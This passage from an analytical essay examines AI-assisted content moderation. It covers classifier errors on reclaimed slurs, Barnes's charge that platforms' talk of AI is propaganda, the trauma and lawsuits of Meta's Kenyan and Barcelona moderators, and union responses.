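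In practice, 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online five months later, and violent ones were no more likely to disappear than others. Twitter removed scams far more often. The researchers conclude that the obstacle is companies' spending on moderation rather than the technology. The simulation covers one day of text posts and assumes quick review, so the exact costs are uncertain. Still, it is the best available support for Barnes's view that AI can only be part of the remedy, and it suggests that AI is a large part.

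Hate speech and extremism overlap only partly. A militia can recruit without using slurs, and these tests are weak evidence of how well software would detect that. Kelley and colleagues (four of the five researchers work at Google) write that platforms rely on matching content against a database to detect violent extremism. They ran workshops with 43 experts on online safety, who expected generative AI to help attackers first and defenders later. Matching may suffer most, because newly generated propaganda has no earlier copy in the database.

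### Who is using the slur

Language models might handle context better than older classifiers because they can take in the whole post. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested this with 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that some members of the insulted group have reclaimed. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post. They compared these judgments with those of four general language models and four systems built for moderation.

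Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Over all three slurs, the systems' kappa scores were between −0.10 and 0.30. They did worst on the n-word, where nearly every score was below zero. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its developers had designed it mainly for conversations with chatbots.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt improved some models' performance and worsened others'. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved the most, but mainly because the change made it more lenient towards all content, including real abuse. The models' explanations repeated the wording of the definitions whatever the verdict, so a written explanation may be less useful to an aggrieved user than it appears.

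Chance and Chang used fairly old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and studied slurs rather than dialect, so their study doesn't directly test the bias Barnes described. They also asked community members to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but a platform often doesn't know whether an author does. Even so, the errors affected Black users' speech most, as Barnes would have predicted.

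### What the platforms do now

In January 2025 Meta cut back some of its automated enforcement. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the change under the title "More speech and fewer mistakes". Meta would keep using software to look for terrorism and other serious violations, but would wait for someone to report less serious ones. This doesn't fit Barnes's picture of companies that always want more AI. Meta probably had other motives besides accuracy. Neumann says that Meta and X have reduced enforcement in the name of free speech, and the legal scholar Valentina Golunova, in *A Misogynistic Glitch?*, connects Meta's change to a right-wing turn among technology companies under the second Trump administration.

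According to Golunova, most moderation decisions on the major platforms are now at least partly automated. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues cite an October 2024 Reuters report that TikTok was cutting hundreds of jobs as it shifted to AI moderation. They argue that without human review, platforms leave up more hate speech and take down more legitimate speech. YouTube and TikTok have promised to use algorithms to close accounts that copy Andrew Tate, an influencer they banned for misogyny.

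### When the rule is the problem

Golunova looks beyond error rates at how platforms use AI to remove posts, close accounts and show posts to fewer people. She argues that each practice fails women in two ways, by missing abuse and by silencing women who object to it. Some abuse stays up because coded spellings get it past filters or because a platform accepts it as humour. Meta removed posts condemning violence against women after an algorithm flagged them as hate speech, and its Oversight Board, which reviews such decisions, later reversed the removal. Facebook repeatedly suspended the Australian feminist Clementine Ford for publicising threats she had received, but did not automatically remove the abuse itself. Tate still has an audience on X after losing his accounts on other platforms.

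These cases don't show how often such mistakes happen, or whether human moderators would make fewer. Golunova argues more convincingly that some of the mistakes begin with the policy. If a company's rules don't cover a kind of misogyny, software that follows them perfectly will leave it up. But she expects AI to remain necessary, and suggests giving users tools, such as Block Party, to filter harassment out of their feeds.

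Behrensen starts from the opposite possibility, that detection becomes accurate, accounts for context and needs little supervision. Software that can detect racists' coded messages would also detect those of dissidents. Governments already describe criticism as extremism or support for terrorism, and Russia has punished mild opposition to the war in Ukraine as defamation of the military. Behrensen concludes that there are good reasons both to improve detection and to leave it flawed, so that people who need to evade it still can.

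Language models make this worry more pressing than it was in 2023. A censor who once needed thousands of labelled examples can now download a model and describe in a paragraph what to suppress. But this also weakens the case for leaving platforms' detection flawed, because a government can use its own software to find dissidents, while users would still have to live with the platforms' mistakes. It seems more useful to limit who can set the rules and to give users a way to challenge them, neither of which depends on the quality of the AI.

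## Human moderators and the charge of propaganda

However good moderation software becomes, people still have to label examples for it, check its decisions and judge the posts it can't. Barnes's charge of propaganda depends on how this work affects them and on whether the companies' talk of AI hides it.

### The job

Nobody outside Facebook seems to know how many people moderate it. Barnes's paper cites estimates from 15,000 to 40,000, and on Cyborg Goddess he mentioned guesses of 50,000 to 100,000, compared with about 70,000 full-time employees. He attributed the uncertainty partly to outsourcing. A platform pays a contractor for decisions at an agreed rate, which gives the contractor a strong incentive to get as many decisions as possible out of each worker.

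*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), a study based on workshops with 33 people who work in and around moderation, reports that moderators typically review hundreds of posts a day, often in countries with low wages, and have seconds to apply complicated rules that keep changing. Some people who moderated Facebook from Nairobi told the Associated Press that they watched horrific material for eight hours a day and earned 60,000 Kenyan shillings ($414) a month, according to Newsday.

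Barnes repeats the journalist Casey Newton's account of a trainee who had to moderate a post in front of her class. She pressed play on a video of a man screaming and begging for his life while someone stabbed him dozens of times. Most moderators sign agreements not to discuss their work, and outsiders know about scenes like this mainly because some broke those agreements. Employers offer counselling, but Barnes told the podcast that many moderators distrust it because they suspect what they say could count against them. He added that some take pride in protecting others from what they see.

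### Injuries and lawsuits

In 2020 Facebook paid $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators and provide mental health treatment, according to the NZ Herald. The settlement doesn't prove that the work caused the moderators' illnesses, but the companies clearly know about the risk. Barnes cites a *Time* report that Accenture, a Facebook contractor, asked many moderators to sign a form acknowledging that they might develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

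The most detailed medical evidence comes from Kenya, where the company Sama moderated Facebook until March 2023. In December 2024, lawyers for former moderators filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reported that he had diagnosed more than 140 of them with PTSD and other conditions. The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* puts the number he examined at 140, so he seems to have diagnosed nearly everyone he saw. Many were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped moderating.

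These numbers don't give the rate of PTSD among moderators in general. Kanyanya examined people who were suing, and those with the worst symptoms may have been the most likely to sue. Losing their jobs may also have made them ill or slowed their recovery. But more than 140 seriously ill people from one contractor's office is a lot, even if all their colleagues were healthy.

The Kenyan litigation began in May 2022, when Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued Meta and Sama. He said Sama fired him in 2019 for trying to form a union, according to Quartz. A larger group sued in 2023, also saying they lost their jobs for organising. They said Majorel, the contractor that took over the work, then refused to hire them, according to MyJoyOnline. The group wants $1.6 billion. Meta and Sama defend their employment practices, and Meta says it never employed the moderators and that a Kenyan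 court can't try the company.

Kenyan judges rejected the argument about jurisdiction in 2023 and again on appeal in 2024. Settlement talks had already failed. Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) describes how the labour court postponed rulings due on 12 February 2026. On 22 April the court ordered senior officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify. By then it had combined Motaung's case with that of 187 others, who accuse the companies of forced labour and human trafficking, according to Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026).

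Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators Who Say the Job Damaged* that the dispute was still going on in November, when a campaign group called The Oversight Lab demanded compensation for the workers and tighter rules for outsourcing. Another 30 former moderators are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

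### From hidden labour to propaganda

To argue that the companies' talk is propaganda, Barnes starts with how much human work AI needs. People do labelling and checking, and sometimes they do the whole job while the user thinks a machine is doing it. Barnes notes that technology firms have recruited people in refugee camps to label data for pennies. The researchers Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri call such jobs "ghost work".

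He then argues that talk of AI hides this labour. The writer Astra Taylor coined "fauxtomation" for services that look automatic but depend on hidden human workers. Users credit the machine with the work these people do and come to think of that work as worth little. Taylor adds that fauxtomation gets people used to the idea that one day nobody will need them, which is unlikely to help moderators who want higher pay.

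The paper is most clearly feminist here. Socialist feminists argued that the economy depends on the unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare that women do at home, which most people don't count as work. Taylor generalises from this when she writes that capitalism grows by "concealing certain kinds of work, refusing to pay for it". Moderation is also a kind of cleaning up, which users notice mainly when someone does it badly. The comparison fits the job's low status better than its pay, because moderators do get wages.

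Barnes then argues that talk of AI turns a moral question into a technical one. Senators may want to know what Facebook owes to people its platform has harmed, but if Zuckerberg answers by promising better classifiers, they end up discussing the classifiers' accuracy. Barnes sees the same shift in the companies' enthusiasm for fixing algorithmic bias, which they can often tackle by collecting more data, without giving up any power. Nobody counts a moderator's PTSD as an "algorithmic harm", so it drops out of the discussion.

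Barnes calls the talk "undermining propaganda" because of these effects. Stanley uses the term for speech that erodes the ideal it seems to serve, whatever the speaker intends.

### Does the charge hold?

Barnes never says exactly which ideal the talk of AI erodes. Accountability seems a better candidate than safety, since he accepts that Facebook's software has helped to remove hate speech and terrorist videos. Zuckerberg went to Congress to answer for his company. On Cyborg Goddess, Barnes imagined a lawmaker who hears that Facebook has its best minds on the problem and concludes that no new law is needed. In that case, a statement Zuckerberg made to be accountable would have made Facebook less accountable, which fits Stanley's definition well.

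But Barnes offers little evidence that this happened. He says his students seem surprised to learn about human moderators, but also that they hadn't thought about it. Most people don't think about who made their shoes either, even though no shoe company has told them that AI did it. The United States has done little to regulate platforms, but Blackwell attributes this to constitutional protection of speech and a long reluctance to regulate speech. The European Union passed its Digital Services Act after years of the same promises about AI.

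An experiment could test the claim more directly. Researchers could show some people Zuckerberg's testimony with the promises about AI and others the same testimony without them, then ask both groups how many people moderate Facebook and whether the government should regulate it. If Barnes is right, the first group should estimate fewer moderators and show less support for regulation. Researchers could also check hearing transcripts to see whether lawmakers drop a subject once a witness mentions AI.

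Secrecy agreements and outsourcing probably hide moderators more effectively than executives' talk about AI does. Zuckerberg gave the Senate a headcount in 2018, and Blackwell cites a figure from Meta of 40,000 people working on safety and security, so Meta admits that the workers exist. Outsiders rarely see their working conditions, which the agreements and outsourcing would hide even if no executive ever mentioned AI. Barnes discusses both practices, but he doesn't separate their effect from that of the talk about AI.

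Keeping moderators at a distance can also have legal advantages. In a separate case, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan institute are suing Meta, alleging that its algorithms spread hatred during the war in Tigray. Gathimba (2026) reports in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the court agreed to hear the case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when they filed it. The moderators' presence in Kenya therefore exposed Meta to a lawsuit there over its recommendation algorithms.

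On Stanley's definition, Zuckerberg's forecast could be propaganda even if it turned out to be true. Suppose a factory owner is asked about injured workers and replies that robots will be doing their jobs in ten years. He may be right about the robots, but he hasn't said what he will do for the workers. The forecast's accuracy still matters, because if good software is close, lawmakers need to know that before they decide what to require of platforms, and telling them isn't a distraction. So progress in AI weakens Barnes's complaint about the remedy much more than his complaint about people who are already ill.

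The charge of propaganda seems plausible for some statements, especially those that executives make to head off regulation, but it doesn't fit everything the companies say about AI. If a statement can be propaganda even when it is sincere and true, critics need evidence of its effect. Otherwise they could call almost any promise of a technical improvement propaganda.

### Would automation spare moderators?

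Gillespie's suggestion that automation may be the only ethical way to moderate is the best reply to Barnes, because it is based on the same harm to moderators that Barnes describes. If the work makes people ill, a company may owe it to them to try to automate it. Barnes leaves the question open, but says that the companies' rhetoric makes it harder to think about.

Whether automation helps depends on how a platform uses it. Take the earlier illustration, in which one post in a thousand breaks the rules and a moderator can check 960 posts a day:

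posts picked at random: 0.1% of 960 = about 1 bad post a day

posts flagged by the first classifier: 8.7% of 960 = about 83

posts flagged at the stricter threshold: 83% of 960 = about 800

A better filter lets the platform employ far fewer moderators, but each of them sees far more bad posts. Many of these would be spam or insults rather than murders, and no platform has people check posts at random. If someone still looks at every flagged post, the filter concentrates the harm on fewer people without removing it.

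Moderators are harmed less when software removes posts before anyone has to look at them. Matching software already does this. When Facebook's software blocked 1.2 million copies of the Christchurch video, moderators didn't have to watch each copy. Classifiers could do the same for new material, but they would wrongly remove more posts. Newton described this as a choice between machines that make mistakes and people who do the job better but can be hurt by it. Barnes objects that a company denies this choice exists when it promises that AI will handle everything.

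Gillespie's "no other ethical way" may also be too strong. Platforms could pay moderators more, slow the pace, limit how much violence each person sees and fund counselling that the employer doesn't control. The Kenyan diagnoses don't show how much this would help, because those moderators viewed terrible material and, by their account, also worked in terrible conditions. If the conditions caused most of the harm, Meta could have prevented it without new technology, but automation is much more urgent if the material was the main cause.

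### Job cuts in 2025 and 2026

Platforms have been cutting moderation jobs, though not always because of AI. TikTok is the clearest case of replacement, since it was already shifting to AI moderation when it cut hundreds of jobs in 2024. The reasons are harder to establish at Meta's contractors. Telus, a Canadian company, laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 because its contract with Meta had ended, it said, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). Meta may have replaced them with software, decided to moderate less, as it did in the United States that January, or moved the work to another contractor, which would only have exposed different people to it.

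Sama announced another 1,108 job cuts in Nairobi in April 2026 after losing a contract with Meta (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Sama had stopped moderating Facebook three years earlier, so the workers were probably doing other work for Meta.

Some of the harm may have moved to people who label data for AI developers. They have to watch a video of a murder to label it for training software, just as a moderator would to review it. The workers who formed an African moderators' union in 2023 included people working for OpenAI, Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Language models should reduce this work because they need fewer labelled examples for each new rule, although people still have to test them. Job figures can't show whether the total harm has gone up or down, and a moderator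 who loses her job to software may still be ill and have less money for treatment.

### Who should put it right

Barnes ends his paper with the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that everyone whose actions help to sustain an injustice shares responsibility for correcting it, though not equally. Young gave four grounds for deciding who should do more: power over the process, privilege (being able to adapt to change without serious hardship), an interest in changing things or keeping them as they are, and the ability to act collectively. Barnes mainly develops power and interest. Meta has the most power, but it profits from the present arrangement, so it will probably need outside pressure to make more than superficial changes. Moderators have the strongest interest in change.

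The other two grounds are easy to apply. Users in rich countries are privileged in Young's sense, because they could put up with slower posting or more advertisements so that moderators had better conditions. Unions and governments have collective ability that a single user lacks. Young's approach also offers a moral answer to Meta's defence that it never employed the Kenyan moderators. Meta set the rules they applied and benefited from their work, whoever signed their contracts. This won't settle the case in Nairobi, where the judges have to apply Kenyan law.

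Young thought that victims share this responsibility too, partly because they often understand an injustice better than anyone else. This may sound harsh when applied to people with PTSD, but she also thought victims were unlikely to succeed without help from less vulnerable people.

Barnes's concern about what moderators know is close to what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls epistemic injustice, wronging people as sources of knowledge, for instance by not taking their word seriously. Barnes doesn't use the term in the paper, but it applies most easily to the secrecy agreements, which keep moderators out of a debate about their own work. According to Conflict of Laws, after Motaung sued, lawyers for Facebook and Sama asked the court to stop him from talking to the press, arguing that he might prejudice the case.

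### Unions and a say over AI

Barnes wants platforms and their contractors to stop suppressing unions, give moderators a chance of promotion, and ask them for their views on policy and on how automation should work. Asking about automation could be a practical way to approach Gillespie's argument, since moderators know which material they would most like to hand over to a machine and which decisions they would not trust it with.

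He has since taken up unions more directly. His Curriculum Vitae lists "Organized Labour Action as AI Governance", a paper written with Emily Cichocki, Nathalie Diberardino and Luke Stark that was under review in October 2025. According to a related Lawfare article about technology companies, terms won by unions often spread to other workplaces and sometimes become law. A moderators' union could bargain for a daily limit on violent videos, or for a rule about which posts software may remove without a person checking. Either would change how a platform uses AI without waiting for a legislature.

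The layoffs in Barcelona show how difficult this could be. The main unions agreed to the redundancy package, but a smaller one, FIST, sued Telus and Meta to get the workers their jobs back. More than half of those laid off had already started legal action over pay that varied with the language they worked in, according to FIST's lawsuit, and some had complained of psychological harm. FIST calls the layoffs retaliation. The companies told the court in September 2026 that the reasons were economic and that their relationship was "purely commercial". Even if FIST fails to prove retaliation, moderators elsewhere can see that bargaining with the contractor that employs them doesn't stop Meta from ending the contract.
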